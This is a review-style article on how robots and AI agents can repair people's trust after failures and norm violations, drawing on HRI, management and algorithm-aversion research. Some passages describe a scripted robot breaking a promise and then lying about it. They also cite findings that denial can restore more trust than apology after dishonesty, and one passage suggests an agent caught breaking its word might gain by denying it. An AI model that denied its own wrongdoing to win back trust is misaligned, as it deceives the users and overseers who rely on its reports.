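# Robot Norm Violations and Trust Repair: What the Research Shows and How Far It Applies to Language-Model Agents

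## Norms, trust and the experiments that test them

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Some HRI research examines how much trust people lose after a robot behaves badly, and whether anything the robot says or does next restores it. Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, date the first discussion of "trust repair" in robotics to 2015.

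A robot delivering lunch trays in a hospital might come up behind a visitor on crutches in a corridor and, without slowing down, push past so closely that she has to grab the handrail. It might then say, "Sorry about that. I'll be more careful next time," and still get the trays to the ward on time.

The delivery itself succeeded, but people expect one another to wait behind someone slower or leave some room when passing. A social norm is a shared expectation like this about how to behave towards others. Taking turns, keeping promises and not insulting people are also social norms. Behaviour that breaks a norm is a norm violation, whether or not the task succeeds. The next time the visitor hears wheels behind her, she may keep walking or flatten herself against the wall. If she is still willing to turn her back on the robot, she trusts it in roughly the sense most researchers use, which is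 a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to control them. Trust repair is anything the robot or the people who run it do to restore lost trust after a failure.

### Failing at the task and breaking a norm

Suppose the robot had instead gone politely around the visitor but taken the trays to the wrong ward. That would be a performance error, a failure to do the task correctly that breaks no social norm. Tian and Oviatt, in *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish performance errors from social errors by their effect on the person. A performance error, such as missing a spoken command in a noisy room, lowers someone's opinion of the robot's competence at a task. A social error, such as interrupting someone, violates a norm and lowers that person's opinion of the robot's social skills and of their relationship with it.

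A social error can have a purely technical cause. When a slow system leaves a long silence mid-conversation, the other person experiences it as rude. Some errors are of both kinds, as when a robot repeatedly misses the same command, which is a failure at its job and also irritates the user until they give up. Tian and Oviatt add that context matters a great deal, since culture and individual differences change how people take the same behaviour.

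An older taxonomy, from Honig and Oron-Gilad's *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), sorts failures by where they come from. Technical failures start in the hardware or software, while interaction failures arise from uncertainty in dealing with the surroundings, other machines and people. Norm violations count as interaction failures, as do mistakes by the human user. The taxonomy also rates every failure on two scales, one for how badly it affects the robot's functioning and one for how badly it affects people's future acceptance of the robot. The shove in the corridor would score close to zero on the first scale and perhaps quite high on the second. Honig, Bartal and colleagues later used a third category, service failures, when they sorted 10,072 Amazon reviews of small household robots in *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn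 About Domestic Robot Failures*.

The two taxonomies can classify the same failure differently. A delayed reply, for example, has a technical cause but a social effect. For questions about trust, it is probably more useful to classify failures by their effect, because a visitor sees the robot push past her but doesn't see the sensor fault that caused it.

Of the 52 studies that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed, almost all used technical failures, and only a handful looked at norm violations. Much of the early evidence on robot failure therefore comes from machines that dropped things or went the wrong way. Norm violations may affect trust differently. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment on robot navigation in which invading someone's personal space reduced trust more than stopping abruptly or taking a corner badly.

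### What people judge when they trust

The definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability, which can both exist without a willingness to take a risk. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating her. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees won't risk bringing it.

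What makes someone willing is partly their own general readiness to trust, and partly how trustworthy the other party seems. Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into three judgements:

- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to.
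- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs has principles of a sort, but most people wouldn't credit them with integrity.

These can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Trustworthiness in this model is also a perception. Some writers, including Ayoub and colleagues, use the word for a property the robot actually has, but the experiments record people's judgments.

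The shove could damage the visitor's trust in the robot's ability, integrity or benevolence. If she thinks the sensors missed her, she may doubt its ability. If she thinks the hospital set it to put punctuality ahead of patients, she may doubt its integrity or benevolence. Esterwood and Robert's *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* applies this scheme to robots. It classes an unintentional mistake as a violation of trust in ability, and acting against a teammate after promising not to as a violation of trust in integrity. As of 2022, the review had found no robot study that explicitly examined a benevolence violation, so it could only suggest what one might look like, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another.

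This model may not fit robots, because Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". Whether people see a delivery robot that way is a main point of disagreement among researchers.

Reliance is what people do with a machine's help or advice, as distinct from what they say they feel about it. Because the hospital has no porters, a nurse may rely on the delivery robot every day without trusting it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes how people who trust a robot too much accept whatever it produces without question, while people who trust too little leave a capable machine unused. More trust is therefore not always better, since the next visitor should be wary if the robot is going to push past her too.

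### The repairs on offer

A repair strategy is a kind of response a robot gives after a failure. Researchers took most of these strategies from studies of how people reconcile. The sample wordings for the first four strategies are from Esterwood and Robert.

| Strategy | What it does | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses regret and admits fault | "I'm sorry I did that" |
| Denial | Rejects blame and points elsewhere | "I didn't mess up ... something else must have happened" |
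| Explanation | Gives the reason for the failure | "my sensors were not calibrated so I missed the object" |
| Promise | Commits to doing better | "I promise I'll do this correctly next time" |
| Compensation | Offers something to make up for the loss | "Your next delivery is free" |

Apologies were the most studied repair strategy in that review, appearing in 12 of the 22 studies, compared with five each for explanations and denials, three for promises and one for compensation. Researchers have studied compensation more since then, for instance in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), an online experiment that included moral violations.

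Apologies and explanations also differ in where they put the blame. A robot can blame itself ("I misjudged the gap"), which is an internal attribution, or outside circumstances ("The corridor was too crowded"), which is an external attribution. In practice, the strategies overlap. In the long explanation used in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the delivery robot blamed a smudged camera, reported that a staff member had cleaned the lens, and promised that the mistake wouldn't recur.

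### A standard experiment, step by step

In most experiments, researchers let trust build, stage a failure, attempt a repair, and measure trust again. Tabatabaei and colleagues did this with 54 people at the University of Melbourne. Each participant sat at a table with a one-armed robot and worked with it on six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fill a printed outline. For each puzzle, the robot placed four pieces and the person placed three.

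The first puzzle went smoothly, and participants then rated their trust in the robot at an average of 6.66 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed by design. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper only partway and carried on as if it held something. After the first failure, average trust fell to 5.69.

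The robot responded to its failures in one of three ways. In the first, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In the second, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised in case it had caused trouble, and asked the person to make any fixes. In the third, it named the fault and apologised, and for the misplaced piece and the failed grip it also corrected the mistake. Every participant saw all three responses, in varying order, and rated the robot again after each failure. Both kinds of acknowledgement left trust higher than silence did after the misplaced piece and the failed grip, but neither made a detectable difference after the freeze.

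The design is careful, but its fullest response combines an apology, an explanation and a physical fix, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of the words. All three failures were also performance errors, and none involved stealing someone's turn or insulting anyone.

In the no-repair condition, the robot fails and then says nothing about the failure. This condition matters because trust can recover without any repair. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people reported more trust in a small humanoid robot over several sessions even though its error rate stayed constant. In an experiment that measured trust only before and after an apology, such a recovery would look like an effect of the apology. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes an online box-sorting task that lacks a no-repair condition, since every participant gets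 either a plain or a humorous apology. This design can show which apology works better, but not whether either works better than silence.

Researchers pool results from different scales by converting them into an effect size, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A half-point gap on a 7-point questionnaire is large if nearly everyone gives the same answer and small if answers vary widely. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert that pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants in this way. All the comparisons were between repair and no repair, and the overall effect was small.

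### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which vary in length and in what they cover. Ayoub and colleagues describe scales with nine to 40 items. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has 20 and covers ethics, transparency and benevolence as well as reliability and competence. The tangram study took four items from its performance half, asking how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. Those items suit a robot that fumbles puzzle pieces, but the visitor in the corridor might rate a robot highly on all four and still want to avoid it.

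Rezaei Khavas lists other weaknesses. Participants may adjust their answers to fit what they think the experimenter wants. Most studies ask about trust only once, at the end, so they miss how it changes. People also report more trust in a robot in hypothetical situations than they show when they face real risk.

Researchers can instead watch what people do, such as whether they follow a robot to an exit or step in and take over its job. Behaviour is harder to fake, but the researcher has to decide which behaviour counts as trust, and someone may follow a robot out of curiosity. Behaviour and questionnaires can give opposite results. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people playing a game with a robot behaved as if they trusted it more when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its default one, but their questionnaire answers indicated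 the opposite.

### Who is really in control

The robots in these experiments are rarely as independent as they look. Researchers write the repair lines in advance, and often a hidden person operates the robot, a method called Wizard of Oz. In a mild case, researchers told participants that the tangram robot was autonomous, and it did move its own arm, but an experimenter in the next room chose which piece it placed and when. Researchers stage the experiments this way so that every participant in a condition sees the same failure and hears the same words.

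Many studies use no physical robot. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) describes a virtual warehouse he built with video-game software. The participant checks serial numbers while a simulated robot fetches ten boxes. The robot violates trust by fetching a wrong box, which loses the participant time and points. Simulations are cheap and safe, and they make large samples practical. But a participant can lose only a few points, which is much less than what is at stake for a person on crutches who needs a handrail.

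### Where language-model agents differ

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that acts through a robot body, software tools or messages to people. From the outside, it may well look like the older machines. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues gathered about 400 videos of people talking with the same model of tabletop robot. In one source study, the robot used ChatGPT to swap personal stories with people, while in another it led coaching sessions that researchers had scripted by hand. Annotators labelled both social errors and good behaviour across the whole collection, and the largest share of all these labels concerned the mechanics of conversation, such as turn-taking.

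Transfer is the question of whether a result from one kind of machine holds for another. We can't answer this from the robot literature alone, partly because Esterwood and Robert deliberately left chatbots out of their review. Several differences between the machines could affect the answer.

In a scripted experiment, the experimenter knows that one group heard an apology and another a denial. A language-model agent composes its own words, so it may combine the two or add an explanation that nobody has checked. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) proposes an approach between these two, in which a language model guides a robot's repairs within a framework of norms.

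A language-model agent can also act through many channels. If it sends a rude email, deletes a shared file or cancels a booking, it may harm someone who has never communicated with it, and its apology may come through a different channel or reach the wrong person. However, it can sometimes restore a deleted file.

Some agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next, while others start afresh each time. "I'll be more careful next time" means little if the agent will remember nothing from today, and the person hearing it usually can't tell which kind of agent they have.

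Finally, one language model serves many people. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, each trial used a robot with a different name so that participants would associate each way of responding with a particular robot. Users of language models may have no such distinct agent to associate with a response. The agent that offended someone on Monday and the one that helps her on Tuesday can be the same model under two names, or different models under the same name.

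## The case that people treat machines as they treat people

If people respond to machines much as they respond to each other, decades of research on how people lose and regain each other's trust would apply to a delivery robot or a language-model agent with little change. The best-known argument for this view, called "computers are social actors", comes from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues, who began testing it on Stanford undergraduates in the early 1990s.

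### Polite to a computer

People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. In their politeness experiment, Nass and colleagues tested whether people do the same when a computer asks about its own performance.

In the procedure that Heyselaar (2023) describes in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave the student a 12-question test, said that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching. Finally, the student rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

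Students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 on an index out of 10, while those who moved to another room to rate it gave it 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Yet the computer had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I". The students used computers every day, so they knew they were dealing with a machine.

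*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews other experiments that extended the result, in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them and reacted to their "personalities". Nass and Moon call these responses mindless, meaning that people apply a social rule out of habit without asking whether it fits. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that people favoured computers on their own team, and that the effects appeared even in people who denied that a computer deserved social treatment.

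Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For nearly all of human history, only living things, and mostly other people, behaved in richly social ways, so people had no reason to check whether a polite voice belonged to a person. On this account, people treat a social cue as real without effort and have to make an effort to disbelieve it.

This explanation would justify applying findings about people to machines. If the cue alone sets off the response, a robot's apology should soften people for the same reason a colleague's does. Knowing that it is only a robot should not prevent this, because the students knew they were using a computer. A language-model agent also gives far more cues than a 1990s desktop. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, report Nass's later list of cues that may lead people to apply etiquette to computers: language,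 voice, a face, displays of emotion, interactivity, apparent engagement with the user, and filling a social role. A text-only assistant that handles customer complaints lacks a voice and a face but can provide all the other cues.

Writers on language models have taken up the thesis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bases its discussion of etiquette on it, and *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even when nothing social lies behind the politeness. *Agentic Large Language Models* also cites as support a finding that models often perform worse when users are rude to them. That finding is less relevant because it concerns how models respond to people rather than how people respond to machines.

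### When the computer is no longer new

In 2022, Heyselaar became the first to directly repeat the politeness experiment, almost 30 years after the original. She used the original scripts and a plain desktop computer, with 132 participants; the original had only ten people in each group. In Heyselaar's study, both groups rated the computer 5.7 on average, with about the same spread of answers.

Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to a machine only while it is new. In the early 1990s, hardly anyone had used a computer that commented on their work. Heyselaar explains earlier studies the same way. They found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. If this is right, people's social responses to language models should fade as the models become ordinary.

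The sorting is somewhat convenient, since it requires chatbots to have been familiar by 2003 and robots to have still been new in 2016. A simpler possibility is that the original study, with only 20 people, overestimated the effect. Heyselaar also points out that participants today may assume all computers are connected. If they thought the first machine had access to what they typed on the second, they may have been polite to both. The replication also tested only politeness, not the effects found in the experiments on reciprocity, teams and personality.

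A defender of the thesis can concede that it fails for desktop computers and still hold that it applies to robots. Lombard and Xu had already argued in 2021 that social cues differ in strength. Any one of their primary cues (a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, or a humanlike or animal-like shape) should be enough to make people respond socially. Secondary cues, such as size, motion and language, prompt a social response only sometimes. A water bottle labelled "drink me", for example, may seem only slightly more social than one labelled "drink it". The desktop computer in the politeness experiment had no primary cues, so it was close to the hardest possible test of the thesis.

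This account suggests that people readily respond to robots socially. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which people felt a stronger social presence from a robot that gave way to them in a hallway than from one that didn't. The delivery robot's situation is similar, and the finding suggests that people notice whether a machine is polite even when it has no face.

Text-only agents are a harder case because Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue, but they add that warm, informal wording and references to oneself strengthen its effect, and that responsiveness should be sufficient on its own. A language model replies to what the user has just said, usually in the first person. Lombard and Xu also describe an early experiment by Nass and Jonathan Steuer in which whether two evaluations came in different voices mattered more than whether they came from different computers. People may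 therefore treat the voice, rather than the hardware, as the one they are dealing with, which would help explain how one language model could seem like several agents.

Newer machines differ from the old ones in more than the strength of their social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A chatbot that remembers its users and adapts to them may bring out more social or less social responses that those experiments couldn't have shown.

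### How each repair works between people

The thesis predicts that a repair strategy will affect people the same way whether a person or a machine uses it. Testing this requires some idea of how each strategy works between people. Esterwood summarises the usual theory, in which each of the four verbal strategies has its own mechanism.

An apology works through forgiveness, in which the listener still believes the offender did wrong but stops holding it against them. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six parts that a full apology can have: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. People most often use the first two.

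Denial works by giving listeners who aren't sure what happened another account, in which the speaker is innocent. Esterwood calls this mechanism "misinforming", on the assumption that most denials are largely false. Robot experiments rarely leave room for doubt, because participants usually see the robot make the mistake. In their 2022 review, Esterwood and Robert contrast two studies. Denials repaired trust in the one where participants heard audio recordings, but not in the one where they watched videos. The reviewers suggest that the audio may have left more to the imagination.

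An explanation works by giving the listener information. If the visitor the delivery robot shoved learns that a sensor failed, she has less reason to doubt anyone's intentions. A promise shifts attention from the past to the future, and it helps only if the listener believes the speaker can change.

Regret and intention both seem to require a mind. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested whether trust repair depends on how much of a mind people see in a robot. They put 400 people, in five groups, through the virtual warehouse task. In four groups, the robot fetched a wrong box three times out of ten and either apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. In the fifth, it made no mistakes. Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity to feel things and its capacity to plan and act on purpose. These perceptions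 affected how well apologies and denials worked.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that social responses are wholly mindless, since a purely automatic reaction shouldn't depend on what someone thinks about the robot's mind. Lombard and Xu's version fits better because it allows for both a mindless route and a mindful one, in which people knowingly attribute human qualities to a machine. But the mindful route means the thesis holds more for some people than for others. Two people may hear the same apology from the same robot, and only one may take it as an apology.

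### Why one dishonest act tells more than one mistake

Among people, the best way to repair trust depends on what the offender seems to have done wrong. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) starts from a difference in how people judge competence and integrity. People assume that a skilled person can sometimes perform badly but an unskilled one can't perform brilliantly by accident, so they learn more about someone's competence from a single success than from a single failure. When judging integrity, they assume that an honest person won't cheat under any circumstances, while a dishonest one will behave well when it is to their advantage or someone is watching. They therefore give more weight to a single dishonest act, such as embezzlement, than to a single honest one.

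An apology confirms guilt, but it also signals that the offender means to do better. After a mistake, the admission does little damage and the intention is believable. After a dishonest act, the admission is very damaging, and later good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty because dishonest people behave well too. Kim and colleagues therefore predicted that apologies would work better after failures of competence and that denials would work better after accusations of dishonesty.

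In their first study, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. Half heard that she had done it because she didn't know the tax code, and half that she had done it on purpose. She then either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics at her old firm.

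When the job candidate was accused of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 5.32 out of 7 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When she was accused of deliberate misreporting, they rated it at 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. Their willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, with smaller gaps, but their ratings of her skill and their general willingness to take a risk on her did not.

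The study had no group in which she said nothing, but a pilot with 71 other students gives a rough baseline. Their willingness to hire her fell from 4.84 to 2.00 after they heard the accusation of deliberate misreporting but before they heard her answer. In the main study, the figure was 3.57 after an apology and 4.45 after a denial. Both responses therefore seem to have helped, but neither fully restored her standing.

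A second study, with 444 students, added a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had either cleared her or found her guilty. The pattern held on four of the five measures, this time including willingness to take a risk. But students generally trusted her less when her response turned out to be untrue. If she had denied deliberate misreporting and the board then found her guilty, willingness to hire her was 2.82, compared with 4.07 if she had apologised. Oddly, students rated her integrity about equally low in both cases. Kim and colleagues worry that such small penalties for lying give guilty people a reason to deny the accusations against them.

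If the pattern holds for machines, a robot should apologise for dropping a tray, but an agent caught breaking its word would regain more trust by denying it. Researchers disagree about whether people forgive a machine's single mistake as readily as a person's, because some people stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, which is called algorithm aversion.

### A robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested the pattern with 82 people from Yale University and the surrounding town. Each sat opposite a humanoid robot called Echo and played a shooting game against it on tablets for ten one-minute rounds. Hitting an asteroid earned ten points. Occasionally, one player received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's ship for 15 seconds. Blasting earned participants about 90 points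 on average and freezing about 58, so participants who froze the robot's ship usually gave up points to do it, which makes the choice a reasonable measure of retaliation.

Before the third round, Echo proposed that neither player freeze the other and promised not to do so. During the round, it froze the participant anyway and immediately said something that made the freeze look like either a mistake (a failure of competence) or a deliberate act (a failure of integrity). After the round, it either apologised or denied what it had done. In the next round, the participant received a power-up.

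| Echo's first reaction | What it said after the round | Participants who froze Echo at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Apology: "I pushed the wrong button. It's my fault." | 3 of 21 |
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Denial: "It wasn't my fault." | 6 of 21 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Apology: "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." | 6 of 20 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Denial: "I promised I wouldn't, and I didn't." | 12 of 20 |

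Overall, 45 percent of participants retaliated after the deliberate act and 21 percent after the blunder. Denial roughly doubled retaliation compared with an apology. One participant wrote, "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me." The anger didn't last, and by the participants' second power-up, two rounds later, the difference between the blunder and the deliberate act had disappeared.

Answers to the trust questionnaire, which participants filled in after the game, were closer to the human pattern. After the blunder, trust averaged 3.54 out of 7 if Echo had apologised and 2.73 if it had denied it. After the deliberate act, trust was slightly higher with a denial than with an apology, as in the accountant study, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The combined effect of offence and response was in the same direction as for the accountant, but only the apology's advantage after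 the blunder, the competence failure, is reliable on its own.

Participants' views on lying also fit the theory. They agreed more strongly that Echo had lied when it apologised for the deliberate act (6.50 out of 7) than when it denied the act (5.05), even though the denial was an additional lie. The apology removed any doubt that Echo had broken its promise, which is why Kim and colleagues expected apologies for dishonesty to backfire.

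Participants' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the human results. The accountant's denial made students more willing to hire her, whereas Echo's denial of a deliberate act produced the most retaliation. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was an immediate, visceral reaction and that the questionnaire captured a calmer judgement. The situations also differed, in that the students heard a rumour about a stranger's old job, while Echo's opponents were the victims and had just heard the robot celebrate.

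Esterwood and Robert (2022) interpret the experiment as conflicting with the human findings, because trust after a denial didn't differ significantly between the blunder and the deliberate act. They say this could mean that people judge robots differently, or that everyone could see what Echo had done. The second explanation seems more likely, since a human opponent who shouted "Yes!" and then denied everything would probably have provoked the same reaction. The experiment can't confirm this because nobody played against a person, and with about 20 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also had no condition in which Echo made no attempt to repair trust, so it can't show whether Echo's apology was better than silence.

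Perhaps the most striking evidence for the social view is a result the experiment wasn't designed to produce. Twenty participants said they had also promised not to freeze Echo, and some had told it so aloud. Of the twenty, 90 percent never froze it, even though it had broken its own promise, compared with 52 percent of the others. They may have been more trusting people, as Sebo and colleagues suggest. Participants were also asked about their promises after the game, when those who had never frozen Echo may have been more likely to remember making one. Still, some people apparently felt bound by a promise they had made to a machine.

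The competence half of the pattern has some support with language models. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil and receiving advice that conflicted with what they already knew. The AI doctor then blamed either itself for retrieving inaccurate information or the user for providing too little. Trust recovered more when it blamed itself, as the research on people would predict for a failure of competence. But blaming the patient is an unusually irritating excuse, so a doctor that blamed a faulty database might have regained more trust. The participants also read a prepared dialogue rather than receiving bad advice themselves.

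## The case that people hold machines to a different standard

The main rival to the "computers are social actors" view holds that people expect machines to be consistent, so they read a single error as a lasting defect. If a delivery robot takes lunch trays to the wrong hospital ward, staff may assume that it has a fault and will keep going to the wrong ward until someone fixes it. They would probably assume that a porter who made the same mistake was tired or had misheard, and would get it right the next day.

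If people hold machines to a different standard, some lessons from research on people would be reversed for machines. Kim and colleagues expected people to forgive a mistake more readily than a dishonest act because even skilled people have bad days. A machine isn't supposed to have bad days, so its ordinary mistakes might count against it about as heavily as a lie counts against a person, and an apology could backfire by confirming a defect that nobody expects to go away.

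*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research that fits this account. People often assume that algorithms perform almost perfectly, and they lose trust in them faster after an error, whatever its context or severity.

### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

The best-known evidence is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They use "algorithm" for any formula or rule that makes forecasts from evidence, and "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their example is a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would readily excuse this mistake if it were their own, but many would hesitate to use a GPS again if it had suggested the detour.

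Dietvorst and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details from real past students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each student had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made more accurate predictions from the same details.

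Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

People who had seen the model make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. A preference for their own forecasts can't fully explain this, because the pattern also held in a study where the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

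Anyone who expected a near-perfect model should lose some confidence in it after seeing its errors, but it makes little sense to switch to a forecaster who has done worse. Dietvorst and colleagues list several explanations from earlier writers, including the belief that people improve with experience while algorithms can't learn, which is close to the idea of a lasting defect. However, their main comparison shows that seeing errors puts people off, but not why. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* proposes another reason that has little to do with accuracy, which is that a human adviser can take some of the responsibility if the advice turns out badly.

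*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. They may mainly dislike being stuck with a fault they can't correct. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point both rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. But people also ignore good advice from each other, so these rejections aren't clear evidence of a special distrust of machines.

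There is also evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot from an algorithm at first and turn against it once they see it fail. Their reaction to the failure matters more for trust repair than their initial expectations.

### How far an apology brings people back

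A 2026 paper in the journal *AI and Society* tested whether an apology would help, which the forecasting studies had not done. Its two experiments compared AI advisers with human experts. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, there was an objective task (estimating weight) and a subjective one (scoring attractiveness). The adviser gave accurate estimates at first and then made a large error.

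After the error, the adviser said nothing, gave a plain apology, apologised and blamed itself, or apologised and blamed something outside itself. The AI blamed itself by saying that the tool didn't yet support certain features in the image, and blamed outside circumstances by saying that the information it had received didn't include similar images.

The experiments measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's:

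weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 60 kg, hears an adviser say 80 kg, and changes their guess to 75 kg. They moved 15 of the 20 kg between their first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1. If the advice matches the first guess, the difference between them is zero and the measure is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

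After the error and apology, the weight of advice fell by 0.45 on average for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. Given the same advice again, the person in the example would now settle on 66 kg if it came from the AI and 68.2 kg if it came from the expert. People therefore reduced their reliance on the AI more, but most of the drop came from the error itself, whoever made it. Their stated confidence in the advice showed no such difference.

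A plain apology from the AI restored neither reliance nor confidence. Adding a reason helped only with reliance, and only on the objective task. On that task, the AI regained more reliance by blaming outside circumstances than by blaming itself. Blaming outside circumstances also worked better for the AI than for the human expert, for both reliance and confidence.

Research on people would predict the opposite, since accepting blame usually helps after a failure of competence. OwnYourAI attributes the difference to users' assumption that an AI's competence is fixed, so an AI that admits a limitation seems to be describing a permanent one. Kim and colleagues' theory would also predict roughly this result if people treat a machine's mistake the way they treat a person's dishonesty, because an offender in that case does better by not admitting fault.

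But the two excuses don't test this cleanly. An AI that has never received similar images will probably fail on such images again, so the fault described by the "outside" excuse is about as lasting as the fault described by the other. The "outside" excuse instead shifts responsibility to whoever chose the information. It may also have told participants more about when to expect another error, which would be a good reason to rely on the AI for different images.

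### Which kind of machine is apologising

Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, found that a human-like AI agent repaired trust better when it apologised by blaming itself, while a machine-like agent did better when it blamed outside circumstances. The 193 participants played an investment game with advice from one of these agents, making 40 choices over five rounds. The agent apologised after losing their trust.

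The result is attractive because it suggests that each view could be right about some machines. People may apply the rules for colleagues to a machine that resembles a colleague, and those for equipment to one that resembles equipment. But the experiment included no human adviser, so it can't show that people treated the human-like agent as they would have treated a person.

Self-blame worked better in other studies. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 people, participants thought AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. Chen and colleagues' AI doctor also did better when it blamed itself. In both studies, though, the alternative was blaming someone else, whereas the AI in the *AI and Society* study blamed missing information. "External attribution"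 therefore probably covers at least two things.

### People and machines side by side

To show that people hold machines to a different standard, a study needs to have a person and a machine commit the same failure. In *When Robot (Vs. Human) Employees Say “Sorry” Following Service Failure*, Wang, Hwang and Guchait (2021) asked 193 Americans to imagine checking into a hotel where a human or robot receptionist couldn't find their booking. The receptionist eventually found it and issued the keys. In half the scenarios, the receptionist also apologised, acknowledged the delay and promised it wouldn't happen again.

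When the receptionist was human, people's intention to return to the hotel averaged 5.02 out of 7 with the apology and 3.65 without it. For the robot, the averages were 4.42 and 4.02, a gap that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue that a robot's apology seems scripted and lacking in empathy. The figures also suggest that people might penalise a human receptionist for failing to apologise, but not a robot, because they don't expect an apology from it. The robot's apology may also have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

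In a second study with 235 people, the effect of an apology depended on age. Among participants aged about 26, a human's apology raised satisfaction with the check-in by 1.18 points and a robot's didn't raise it. Among those aged about 46, the robot's apology raised satisfaction by 1.18 points and the human's made no reliable difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that older travellers are less used to robots and want them to communicate more. *When customers know it's AI* (2025) compared human and language-model messages to customers after a service failure and found a similar pattern, with participants who were more familiar with generative AI also being more critical. People may therefore learn to hold machines to a different standard partly by using them.

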